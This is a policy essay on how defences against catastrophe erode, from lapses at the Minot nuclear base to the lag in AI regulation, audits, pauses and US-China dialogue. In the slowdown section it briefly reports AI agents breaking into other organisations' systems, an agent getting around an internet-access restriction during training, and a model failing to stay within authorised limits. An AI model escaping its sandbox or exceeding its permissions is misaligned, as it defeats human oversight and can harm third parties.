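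Procedures at Minot had been slipping for years. Crews were supposed to finish the first check, which should take about 45 minutes, before doing anything else, but they had begun attaching the trailer while it was still going on. Staff had once marked racks of unarmed missiles with placards on several sides and surrounded them with orange cones, but by 2007 they used a single sheet of paper. The Air Force had also stopped requiring each crew to sign for bomber weapons by serial number, and some people did not think "verify" meant physically looking.

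When a shortcut saves time and nothing goes wrong, people come to regard it as the proper way to work, and the next shortcut then seems like a small step. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger, calls this the normalisation of deviance.

Inspectors did not stop the decline. *Nuclear Inspections Lacking*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that retired general Larry Welch, who led the inquiry, told senators that inspections had become too narrow to show whether a unit was ready. Senior officers were also less attentive to nuclear work. The most senior person on the Air Force's headquarters staff who dealt with nuclear weapons every day had once been a general but was now a colonel. After the Cold War, bomber crews took on mostly conventional missions, and they typically told the inquiry that nuclear work took 5% to 20% of their time.

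Most of these changes were made for good reasons, according to the Defense Science Board, but nobody had considered their combined effect. A 1995 review had warned that the bomber force would soon lose its nuclear experience without a deliberate effort to renew it. Other warnings followed for a decade, with little result. In 2008, a second inquiry, by the Task Force on Nuclear Weapons Management, also considered a 2006 case in which the military had mistakenly sent missile parts to Taiwan. The inquiry described "a serious erosion of focus, expertise, mission readiness, resources, and discipline".

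### A century of staff changes

Suppose an organisation's staff changes every four years, and each change preserves 95% of some capacity, such as handling weapons safely or diagnosing a rare disease. After a century, or 25 changes, about 28% of the capacity is left (0.95²⁵). The decline is hard for staff to notice, because someone who stays through two changes sees a loss of only about 10%. To keep 90% of the capacity for a century, each change would have to preserve about 99.6% of it.

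Regular training makes a large difference. If training after every change restores half of what is missing, the capacity settles at about 95%. If it restores only a tenth, the capacity settles at about 70%. But trainers have to know what is missing, which is difficult once the last person with the skill has gone.

The 95% figure is an illustration, and real losses are less even. A wave of retirements can remove most of a skill within a year or two, as probably happened with Fogbank. New staff can also improve on what their predecessors did.

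### Backups that fail together

A society can protect itself against the decay of one defence by having several. If three defences each fail 10% of the time, and their failures are independent, all three fail together 0.1% of the time.

Shared causes can make the real risk much higher. Suppose there is also a 2% chance of an event that disables all three layers at once, such as a budget cut. The chance that they all fail is then 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about 2.1%, which is 21 times the 0.1% chance without such an event. Adding a fourth layer that the same cut would disable only lowers the chance of total failure from 2.10% to 2.01%. Halving the chance of the budget cut would lower the chance of total failure to 1.1%.

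The four checks at Minot were much less independent than they looked. If each had independently missed one error in ten, all four would have missed only one in 10,000. But ground crews and aircrews were both confused about what the procedure required, and everyone probably assumed that the missiles were unarmed. All four checks also took place at the same base, and the check that caught the error took place at another.

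Medical stockpiles could have the same weakness. *Preparedness Starts with Ready Jurisdictions* (2026), from ASPR, the federal agency responsible for the national stockpile, describes a programme to help American states build their own. Separate warehouses protect against a local accident or a blocked road. But if one federal budget paid for all of them, a single vote in Congress could cut the funding and leave them all to run down.

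### The 100-year limit for nuclear waste

Nuclear-waste regulators have had to plan for the failure of institutions, because some waste stays dangerous for many thousands of years. The US Environmental Protection Agency's 1985 rules for deep disposal require the builder of a repository to show that it will contain the waste for 10,000 years. The builder's calculation may rely on guards, fences and monitoring to prevent accidents for only the first 100 years after disposal. After that, the calculation must rely on other barriers, such as the rock and the seals.

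Under the rule, operators should keep guards and other active institutional controls in place for as long as practicable, even beyond a century, but they cannot rely on these controls after the first 100 years to prove that the site is safe. That limit may be generous, since a typical international organisation has perhaps a one in three chance of lasting that long.

The rules also require permanent markers and records to warn people who might dig or drill at the site. In the early 1990s Sandia National Laboratories asked two teams of specialists to design markers for a repository in New Mexico. They proposed fields of huge stone spikes, pictures of frightened faces and warnings in several languages, among other ideas. In 1984 the linguist Thomas Sebeok had suggested an "atomic priesthood" that would pass on the warning through ritual and legend and update it as languages changed.

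Nobody can test whether people thousands of years from now will understand a warning. A frightening monument might attract treasure hunters, as Egyptian tombs attracted robbers. Sebeok's priesthood would have to outlast almost every organisation in history. When the Department of Energy asked to count markers and records towards the safety of the New Mexico site, the Environmental Protection Agency refused.

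### What keeps a defence working

The remedies differ in what they cost and in how well they have worked.

| Remedy | Main cost | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Passive safety | High at the start, low afterwards | Good, where the danger is a material |
| Exercises | Staff time | Good at finding faults, poor at getting them repaired |
| Protected funding | Legislators cannot easily move the money | Good while the protection lasts |
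| Mandatory drills and inspections | Staff time and pressure to pass | Mixed |
| Bodies for future people | A small budget and some delay to present projects | No proven effect on catastrophic risk |

Passive safety is protection that keeps working after people stop maintaining it. One example is sealing waste in deep rock. Another is Russia's conversion of 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from its weapons programme into fuel for American power stations, which it did by diluting the uranium between 1993 and 2013. Nobody can make a bomb from that fuel without enriching it again, even if it is left unguarded. Passive safety is the best remedy where it is available, but it cannot detect a new disease or repair a newly discovered software weakness.

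Protective work needs practice. Exercises cost little and often reveal problems in time to fix them, but someone still has to fund the fixes. In 2016 a British exercise, Cygnus, showed that the country could not cope with a severe influenza pandemic. When Covid-19 arrived, the government had carried out only some of the exercise's recommendations.

Protected funding makes repairs more likely. In 2004 Congress set aside $5.6 billion for Project BioShield to buy medical defences over up to ten years. This gave companies a reason to develop products with no ordinary market, and the government used it to buy MVA-BN. But Congress diverted some of the money, and after ten years the programme went back to yearly budgets. Long commitments can also leave a government paying for defences against threats that are no longer current.

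Making drills and inspections a legal duty prevents managers from quietly dropping them. Voluntary promises are weaker, as AI companies have shown by withdrawing some of their own. But compulsory tests can become unreliable too. After the Minot incident, the Air Force put its nuclear bombers and missiles under a single command. In 2014 it discovered that dozens of missile officers at a base in Montana had cheated on proficiency tests or known about the cheating. Commanders had treated near-perfect scores as essential for promotion. Surprise drills run by outsiders would be harder to cheat on, and units would have less reason to cheat if they could admit faults without ruining careers.

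The people who would gain most from long-term upkeep may not have been born yet, so they cannot vote for it. *Anticipatory Governance for Preventing and Mitigating Catastrophic and Existential Risks* (Boyd and Wilson, 2021) describes the result in New Zealand, where elections come often, departments are busy with daily work, and nobody is accountable for risks that concern several departments. The country's pandemic planners concentrated on influenza and had not considered closing the border, one of the measures that worked best against Covid-19. Boyd and Wilson propose an independent public body to assess all extreme risks together and publish its reasoning.

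John and the philosopher William MacAskill would go further, with four proposals summarised in *The Long View* (Cargill and John, 2021): government research institutions and archivists, assessments of how policies would affect posterity, futures assemblies, and legislative houses for future generations. Archivists could help prevent another loss of knowledge like Fogbank. A legislative house would have more power, but its members could only guess what future people would want, and they might present their own preferences as those of posterity.

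The bodies governments have actually created are weaker, and some did not last. Israel's parliament established a Commission for Future Generations in 2001 and let it lapse after one five-year term. Hungary created a separate commissioner in 2008, then reduced the post to a deputy of its general ombudsman in 2012. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, who can review what public bodies do and make recommendations but cannot overrule them. The Welsh office is cheap, and its work is mostly on issues such as transport, health and housing, so it offers little evidence about catastrophic risk.

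A commissioner who criticises the government usually depends on it for money. A budget fixed several years ahead would make the commissioner more independent, and so would a rule that only a two-thirds vote could abolish the post.

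## Why AI rules fall behind, and ways to keep them current

A defence with steady funding and trained staff can still fail if its rules address the threats of ten years ago. Governance lag is the time between a capability appearing and an authority enforcing rules about it. This process has five steps. Somebody has to notice that the capability exists and matters. Enough people have to agree that it needs a rule, and legislators have to write and pass one. The rule usually takes effect months or years later, so that companies can prepare. Finally, the authority needs staff and powers before it can enforce the rule.

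Similar laws can go through these steps at very different speeds. California and New York both regulate developers of frontier models, the most powerful AI models of their time. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect about three months later. New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, but the governor did not sign the final version until 27 March 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). The state opened a registration portal for developers that November, and its Attorney General announced an enforcement unit a week later. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, more than 18 months after the legislature first passed it.

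### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to control because few people depend on it, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, companies have invested in the technology and customers rely on it, so control is slow and expensive.

Leaded petrol went on sale in the United States in 1923. Refiners and carmakers built their plants and engines around it, and the country began to phase it out only in the 1970s. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. Doctors had warned about the lead as early as 1925, so ignorance only partly explains the delay. Companies were also profiting from leaded petrol, and governments chose to believe their assurances.

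Collingridge recommended keeping decisions reversible, since nobody can foresee every harm. A company can withdraw a dangerous model that runs only on its own computers, but it can't recall one whose weights it has published. The decision to publish a model's weights therefore needs attention before anyone has proof of harm.

Testing also partly resolves the dilemma for AI, because tests such as AISI's simulated network attacks can reveal a dangerous capability before anyone has used it. But legislators still have to agree that a test result justifies a rule when nobody has been hurt yet.

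### How far capability moves while a rule is on its way

Suppose a capability doubles every d months, and a rule takes L months to go from its drafters' first look at the problem to enforcement. The capability doubles L/d times in that period, so the rule ends up applying to systems 2^(L/d) times as capable as the ones its drafters had in mind.

A common measure of AI capability is the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, produces this measure and estimates that the length has doubled about every seven months over the long run, but several estimates in 2026 were near four months. For cyber tasks, AISI estimated a doubling time of about eight months in 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026.

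| Measure | Doubling time | Growth in 12 months | In 24 months | In 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR task length, long-run trend | 7 months | 3 times | 11 times | 35 times |
| METR task length, 2026 estimates | 4 months | 8 times | 64 times | 512 times |
| AISI cyber tasks, 2025 estimate | 8 months | 3 times | 8 times | 23 times |
| AISI cyber tasks, February 2026 estimate | 4.7 months | 6 times | 34 times | 202 times |

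If AI capability doubles every four months, it grows 64-fold during a 24-month lag and eightfold during a 12-month lag. Halving the lag reduces the growth factor to its square root. Slowing AI progress so that capability doubles every eight months would have the same effect. To limit growth to fourfold at the four-month doubling time, legislators would have to finish all five steps in eight months.

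A 64-fold increase in task length does not make a model 64 times as dangerous. METR's tasks are mostly software problems with a clear right answer, and METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Progress on these tasks is also poor evidence of how much a model could help with biological weapons. Danger can also rise faster than task length. In AISI's simulated attack, for example, a model that improves from completing 22 steps to completing all 32 goes from failing to take over the network to succeeding. AISI's cyber measure is closer to a real threat than METR's, but neither accounts for what defenders do in the meantime.

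The formula also applies only to rules that depend on what AI could do when legislators wrote them. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has had the power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices since 1938. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that in 2026 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, used existing law to open an investigation into several leading AI companies. But a general law like this mostly works after harm has occurred, which is too late to prevent a catastrophe.

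Disclosure duties also go out of date slowly. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. A duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours, for example, would suit the next model as well as the current one. But it only informs the government, which needs a separate power to stop what the company is doing.

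### The long road of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is the most ambitious attempt at a general law on AI, and its timetable shows how the time taken by each step adds up. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed it on 21 April 2021.

| Date | What happened | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 19 |
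| December 2023 | Parliament and member states agree on the text | 32 |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 39 |
| August 2025 | Duties begin for developers of general-purpose models | 51 |
| August 2026 | The Commission gains the power to enforce those duties | 63 |
| December 2027 | Duties begin for high-risk uses such as hiring | 79 |
| August 2028 | Duties begin for AI in products such as medical devices | 87 |

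The proposal sorted AI systems by what people use them for. It banned a few uses and set strict duties for "high-risk" ones, such as selecting job applicants or controlling critical infrastructure. These categories did not fit a model like the one behind ChatGPT, which can write a poem, a job advertisement or a computer virus. Legislators added a chapter on general-purpose models after negotiations on the rest had begun.

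For those models, 44 months passed between ChatGPT's release and the start of the Commission's enforcement powers. Over that period, task length would grow about 80-fold if it doubled every seven months and about 2,000-fold if it doubled every four. METR has measured growth on this scale. GPT-4, the leading model when the European Parliament settled its position in June 2023, had a task length of 3.5 minutes. GPT-5, released the week after the duties began in August 2025, had one of 214 minutes, about 60 times as long. METR later corrected its method, which cut the values for recent models by up to 20%.

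The chapter on general-purpose models presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, but the Commission can change this threshold without a new act of Parliament. Developers of such models must assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

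The EU was due to begin enforcing its duties for high-risk AI in August 2026, but it postponed them because European standards bodies were late with the technical standards the duties depended on. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the postponement entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline. The law that postponed the duties also bans, from December 2026, AI tools that make intimate images of people without consent. The Commission had proposed that law in November 2025, so the EU took about eight months to delay duties that had taken more than three years to create.

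Some of this delay was deliberate, because companies need time to learn what a law requires. The postponed duties also mostly don't concern catastrophic misuse, which falls mainly under the chapter on general-purpose models. That chapter is now enforceable. However, the law began in 2021 with uses such as hiring software, and it covers national-scale attacks only because lawmakers widened its scope partway through the legislative process.

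### Duties that depend on measured capability

A rule can require a developer to have specified safeguards in place if a test shows that its model has a particular dangerous capability. The developer must meet this requirement before it trains the model further or releases it. Because legislators agree on these conditions in advance, later test results can trigger the requirement without another vote.

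AI companies tried this first, in their own safety frameworks. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, and OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework, which ranks dangerous capabilities as "High" or "Critical". OpenAI first treated a model as High for cyberattacks in February 2026. On 1 September it classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical, and Axios reported that OpenAI would restrict the model's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Few legislatures could have written a new rule in the seven months between those two decisions.

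The weakness of such a framework is that the company can rewrite it. Anthropic had promised to pause development of more capable models if its safeguards were not adequate. A new version of its policy, in effect from 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic reasoned that if a careful company stops alone, it leaves the lead to less careful ones. This may well be true, but it means the pledge no longer covers the very situation it was for, since competition is strongest when capability is growing fast. A company could not drop a law so easily, and the law would bind its competitors too.

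American state AI laws apply to models based on the computing power used to train them, rather than their measured capability. California, New York and Illinois all cover models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, with heavier duties for developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Computing power is easy to count before anyone tests the model, but a fixed threshold becomes outdated as training grows more efficient. Researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI trends, estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given level of language performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match a 10^26 model with a tenth as much computing about 27 months later and stay under the threshold.

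The threshold can also become too broad. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) predicts that it will cover more companies as computing gets cheaper. A fixed threshold can therefore cover harmless models while missing dangerous ones.

Testing the capability itself avoids this, if the test is good enough. A model passed AISI's hardest network test on the first serious attempt, so a rule triggered by that test would have gone from never applying to always applying almost overnight. A series of increasingly difficult tests would give the warning that a single difficult test does not, and so would a rule that puts the burden of proof on the developer. OpenAI took the second approach in August 2026, when it tightened controls on GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out that the model was Critical.

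### Leaving the details to an agency

A legislature can set a law's aim and let an agency write and update the technical standards. This works well when updates don't require renegotiating the whole law. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has a similar procedure. If consensus fails, members can tighten the timetable for a listed chemical by a two-thirds majority, and the change binds every member six months later without a new ratification. Members have repeatedly used this procedure to bring phase-out dates forward. Adding a new chemical is harder because it requires an amendment that each state ratifies.

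The treaty had advantages that AI rules lack. A few companies made most of the chemicals, substitutes became available, and scientists could measure the ozone layer. Governments also had no military reason to want more of the chemicals. The treaty's design is still useful because it pairs a quick procedure for details with a slow one for the main commitments.

New York has made a modest start with the RAISE Act, which is implemented by DIGIT, a new office within the state's financial regulator. Large developers must send DIGIT summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. The office's guidance sets a quarterly deadline, but the law lets it agree on a different reasonable schedule with a developer, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). DIGIT could therefore ask for more frequent reports without new legislation.

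Delegation can also shift the delay to the body that receives the work. The EU left the technical standards for high-risk systems to expert bodies, and the standards were late, which held up the law. Agencies compete with AI companies for the same few specialists and pay them much less. The companies also know the technology best, so their staff may end up writing most of a standard that is supposed to restrain their employers.

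In the United States, courts can also make it harder to keep rules current. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. An agency that stretches an old law to cover a new capability is now more likely to lose in court. Congress can avoid this by explicitly authorizing the agency to update a list or a threshold, but it has to anticipate that need when it writes the law.

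### Reviews and expiry dates

Legislators can also build future reassessment into a law. A review clause requires somebody to reassess the law by a certain date, while a sunset clause ends the law on a set date unless legislators vote to renew it. Opponents sometimes accept a law more readily if it will expire, which can shorten the time needed to agree on it.

The interval between reviews has to match the pace of the technology. If capability doubles every four months, it grows eightfold between yearly reviews and more than 500-fold over three years. New York requires large developers to review their safety frameworks at least once a year, and to publish any important change with its justification within 30 days. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan proposal in Congress that would make large developers address and disclose catastrophic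 risks, while barring states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. Because the bar would expire, states could act again if the federal duties fell behind, but capability could grow a great deal before then.

Expiry dates are dangerous for laws that provide working protection, because the protection can lapse even when almost nobody has decided it is no longer needed. From 2007 the American government inspected chemical plants that terrorists might attack or steal from, and checked the names of people with access against a terrorist watchlist. The programme's legal authority was due to expire in July 2023. The House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but one senator objected to a quick vote in the Senate, and the authority lapsed. Two years later Congress had still not restored it.

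New START also ended on a fixed date with nothing to replace it. Defences against catastrophe would be safer if the protection stayed in force by default and only its details, such as a computing threshold, had an expiry date. If an agency failed to renew the threshold in time, a stricter one could then take effect. Companies would want that review to happen, whereas they would rather avoid a review when a protective law is about to expire.

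A review does not need to change anything, however. The NPT has had one every five years, and the last three ended without agreement.

### Evaluators and auditors from outside

New York requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, and within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California allows 15 days. These deadlines help the government learn of problems sooner, but New York's period starts only when the developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred. In July 2026, OpenAI took nine days to connect the attack on Hugging Face with its own agents. A 72-hour deadline would not have shortened that delay, even if the attack had met the law's definition of an incident.

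Outsiders with access to a company's models might notice sooner. Illinois is the first state to require a yearly independent audit of large frontier developers, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state AI laws. The developer publishes a redacted summary of the audit, and the state's emergency agency and Attorney General receive the full report.

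The audits begin on 1 January 2028, almost 18 months after the signing. At the rate AISI estimated in February 2026, cyber capability would grow about 14-fold in that time, and about sixfold between yearly audits. Legislators moved back the bill's original 2027 start date, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*.

An audit under this law also checks whether the developer complies with the law's section on safety frameworks, rather than testing the model. The auditor's report has to describe any failure to comply, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Because each developer writes its own framework, a company could pass by following one that requires little, while a company with a demanding framework would fail for breaking one of its rules.

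TechNet, an industry group, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The bill's sponsor in the House, Daniel Didech, replied that specialist firms and large accounting firms could already do the work. Both may be right, because an accountant can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, but deciding whether those tests were good enough takes a different kind of expert.

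Who pays an auditor may matter more than the auditor's skill. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested this in a two-year experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). Plants normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and those auditors regularly reported readings just under the legal limit when the true readings were above it. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and the plants then polluted less.

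Illinois lets the developer hire its own auditor. If the results from Gujarat carry over, the state could make the audits much more truthful by choosing the auditors itself and paying them from a levy on developers. Measuring smoke is simpler than judging an AI model, so the experiment may be better evidence about auditors' honesty than about their competence. New York is closer to this arrangement. Its new research centre at Binghamton University will evaluate advanced systems and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that donations and capital of $55 million support the centre, so its independence will depend partly on who the donors are.

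Yearly visits are also slow to catch problems. Evaluators embedded in a company all year, with access to models before release, could spot a problem within days. Anthropic committed to this arrangement in September 2026, and OpenAI promised to match it. But evaluators who work alongside the staff they are checking can start to think like them, as bank supervisors have found. The arrangement is also voluntary, so a company could end it after an unwelcome finding.

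Penalties are small relative to the companies' revenue. New York can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and Illinois up to $3 million per violation. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, $3 million is 0.6% of annual revenue, and for the largest developers it is far less. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of revenue is much larger. Publicity may be a stronger sanction than fines in the American states, at least for companies that need the trust of business customers.

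The three states have about a fifth of the country's population but, by legislators' estimate, roughly 40% of its AI market, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). A company that sells one model nationwide will probably follow their rules everywhere, so three states that agree can set a national standard faster than Congress can, unless Congress overrules them.

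### The White House accord

The federal government has chosen voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's preferred name for AI. Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* sets out its four layers:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and use, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical threats and to models that break into other systems
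- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator who checks them independently
- a committee of independent board members who make sure the company fixes any problems

The accord has no penalties and no supervising agency, though Trump called it "morally binding". It doesn't define what an auditor has to test, and it doesn't cover developers that did not sign.

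On 3 December, officials met the companies to set deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the January deadline.

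On paper, the accord is much faster than legislation. The auditors are due three months after the signing, compared with almost 18 months in Illinois. On AISI's February estimate, cyber capability would grow by about half in the shorter period and 14-fold in the longer one. But each company chooses and pays its auditor, as the Gujarat plants did, and Anthropic's dropped pledge shows that voluntary promises can fail under competition. The accord will have been worth signing if the auditors publish criticism and the companies act on it. A law could then adopt standards that already work, and so take less time to write.

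Trump announced a federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October 2026, with a report on AI's risks and opportunities due within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The deadline is therefore the start of February 2027. The task force is also considering whether existing liability law can hold AI companies responsible for wrongdoing, which would avoid waiting for a new statute.

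### Slowing capability itself

If rule-making can't speed up, slowing AI development could help it keep pace. AI companies paused some of their work in 2026 after their models broke into other organisations' systems. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. It kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

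OpenAI went further in September. During a training run on the 20th, an agent got around a restriction on internet access and sent queries to an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI would pause all other training, evaluation and use involving tools for its most capable models. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept within its authorised limits in internal tests.

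These pauses show that a leading company can stop valuable work at short notice, which many people had doubted. But they were short and covered only some activities. If capability doubles every four months, and every developer had stopped all progress for two weeks, systems would be about 8% less capable than otherwise when a rule took effect. Halving the growth factor would require a four-month pause. OpenAI said in September that it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. By 1 December AISI had published its tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, so the interruption probably did not delay the next model by much.

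Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed more lasting measures in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September: evaluators embedded in each company, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing, and Elon Musk endorsed the call. Only the proposal for evaluators has led to firm commitments so far, and it is the only one of the three that a company can carry out by itself.

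Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed. On 15 September, ETV Bharat reported, he suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own Muse models over safety and security concerns. His position implies that each company can judge for itself when to wait. That works if the company would suffer most of the harm from a wrong decision, but in a catastrophe nearly all of the harm would fall on other people. A company that waits while its rivals go ahead also loses customers, whether or not the delay was needed.

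Trump rejected a slowdown more bluntly. In September he said the country needed only a smart president as its guardrail and called the fear of an AI takeover a hoax, according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026). In November, after the Democrats had won the midterm elections, he told CBS that he didn't "mind guardrails" and would work with Democrats on them. *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) reports that he still opposed any rule that would leave the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. The Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, so his willingness to work with them may soon be tested.

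Trump was wrong to argue that China has no guardrails. Since 2023, China has required many providers of public chatbots to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. But those rules mainly cover political content and do little to prevent catastrophic misuse, so his worry about a one-sided slowdown has some basis.

Competition law is another difficulty, because companies that agree to release products more slowly look much like a cartel, whatever their motives. Ferguson, whose agency enforces competition law, has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep rivals out. The leading developers would gain from a slowdown that preserved their lead, which is a reason for a government to set the pace and apply the same limits to everyone.

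A slowdown that changes nothing about the next model only postpones its dangers, so Jones's comparison with Russian roulette applies to it too. Four months would be enough to fix a known fault in a company's test environment, but not to write a law in most countries. Chip factories would keep running during a pause in training, so developers could quickly recover some of the lost progress once it ended.

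### The dialogue between the United States and China

A lasting slowdown would need China's agreement. On 25 September 2026, the US and Chinese governments announced what the White House calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue, to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a direct channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

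Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported that Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026).

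In November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding extends that promise to all major military action. Bessent described no way of checking whether either side keeps to it. "Involved" is also a weak word, since it covers an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in three seconds.

The US and China kept competing while they talked. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Trump opposed global AI rules at the same gathering of Pacific leaders, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough on AI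 or anything else.

Even willing governments would struggle to negotiate binding limits in time. Makrehchi (2025) argues in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* that AI spreads so easily that rules have to work at "software speed", and that treaties may be too slow. He doesn't explain how a government could act that fast and stay accountable. He also notes that societies eventually brought earlier upheavals, from the printing press to the internet, under some control, though it took decades.

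In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) cite three differences that Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison identified between AI and nuclear arms control. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments led the development of nuclear weapons. AI is digital and needs less visible infrastructure. It can also change substantially during negotiations.

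Verification is also harder for AI than for missiles. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors measured neutron emissions to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. No comparable instrument can yet show what an AI model will do. A treaty could instead limit computing power, which inspectors could at least count.

Fujimoto and Benz therefore think it may be too early for AI arms control. For now, they see more promise in confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and contact without limiting what either side may have. The incident channel is one such measure. Countries can agree on these measures quickly after a scare. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up their hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, but did not sign their first agreements limiting nuclear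 missiles until 1972.

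## Restricting access and preparing for wider access

When rules come late, a society can still restrict access to a dangerous capability or, assuming the capability will spread, build defences before it does. Restriction has helped limit nuclear weapons to nine states, but that success relies on physical properties of uranium and plutonium that software lacks.

### Why restriction works for nuclear weapons

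The hardest part of making a nuclear bomb is producing the fissile material. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, and separating it from the rest takes large plants full of specialised machinery. Plutonium has to come from a reactor. According to Stephen Schwartz's *Atomic Audit* (1998), about 84% of the Manhattan Project's money went to Oak Ridge and Hanford, the sites that produced the uranium and plutonium. Only 4% went to Los Alamos, where scientists designed the first bombs.

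Restricting knowledge is a weaker barrier than restricting fissile material. In the mid-1960s the Livermore weapons laboratory in California asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources. Within about three years they had a design that the laboratory considered credible. They would have needed further skills to build it, but without fissile material they could not have built a bomb at all.

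Inspectors can also count fissile material, because it has weight and gives off radiation, and a state that hands over 25 kg no longer has it. The safeguards under the Non-Proliferation Treaty depend on these properties. Suppliers have evaded controls on equipment, most seriously when the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. But Libya was still far from having a bomb when it gave up its programme in 2003, years after its first purchases.

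### What is different about AI

A thief who copies a model leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice, and anyone with a copy can make more. Makrehchi contrasts nuclear fission, which needs rare materials and complex infrastructure, with AI models, which spread cheaply once someone releases the weights.

The cost of reaching a given level of AI capability also keeps falling. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that the computing for OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Twenty-nine organisations had trained models using more computing power than GPT-3 by 2024.

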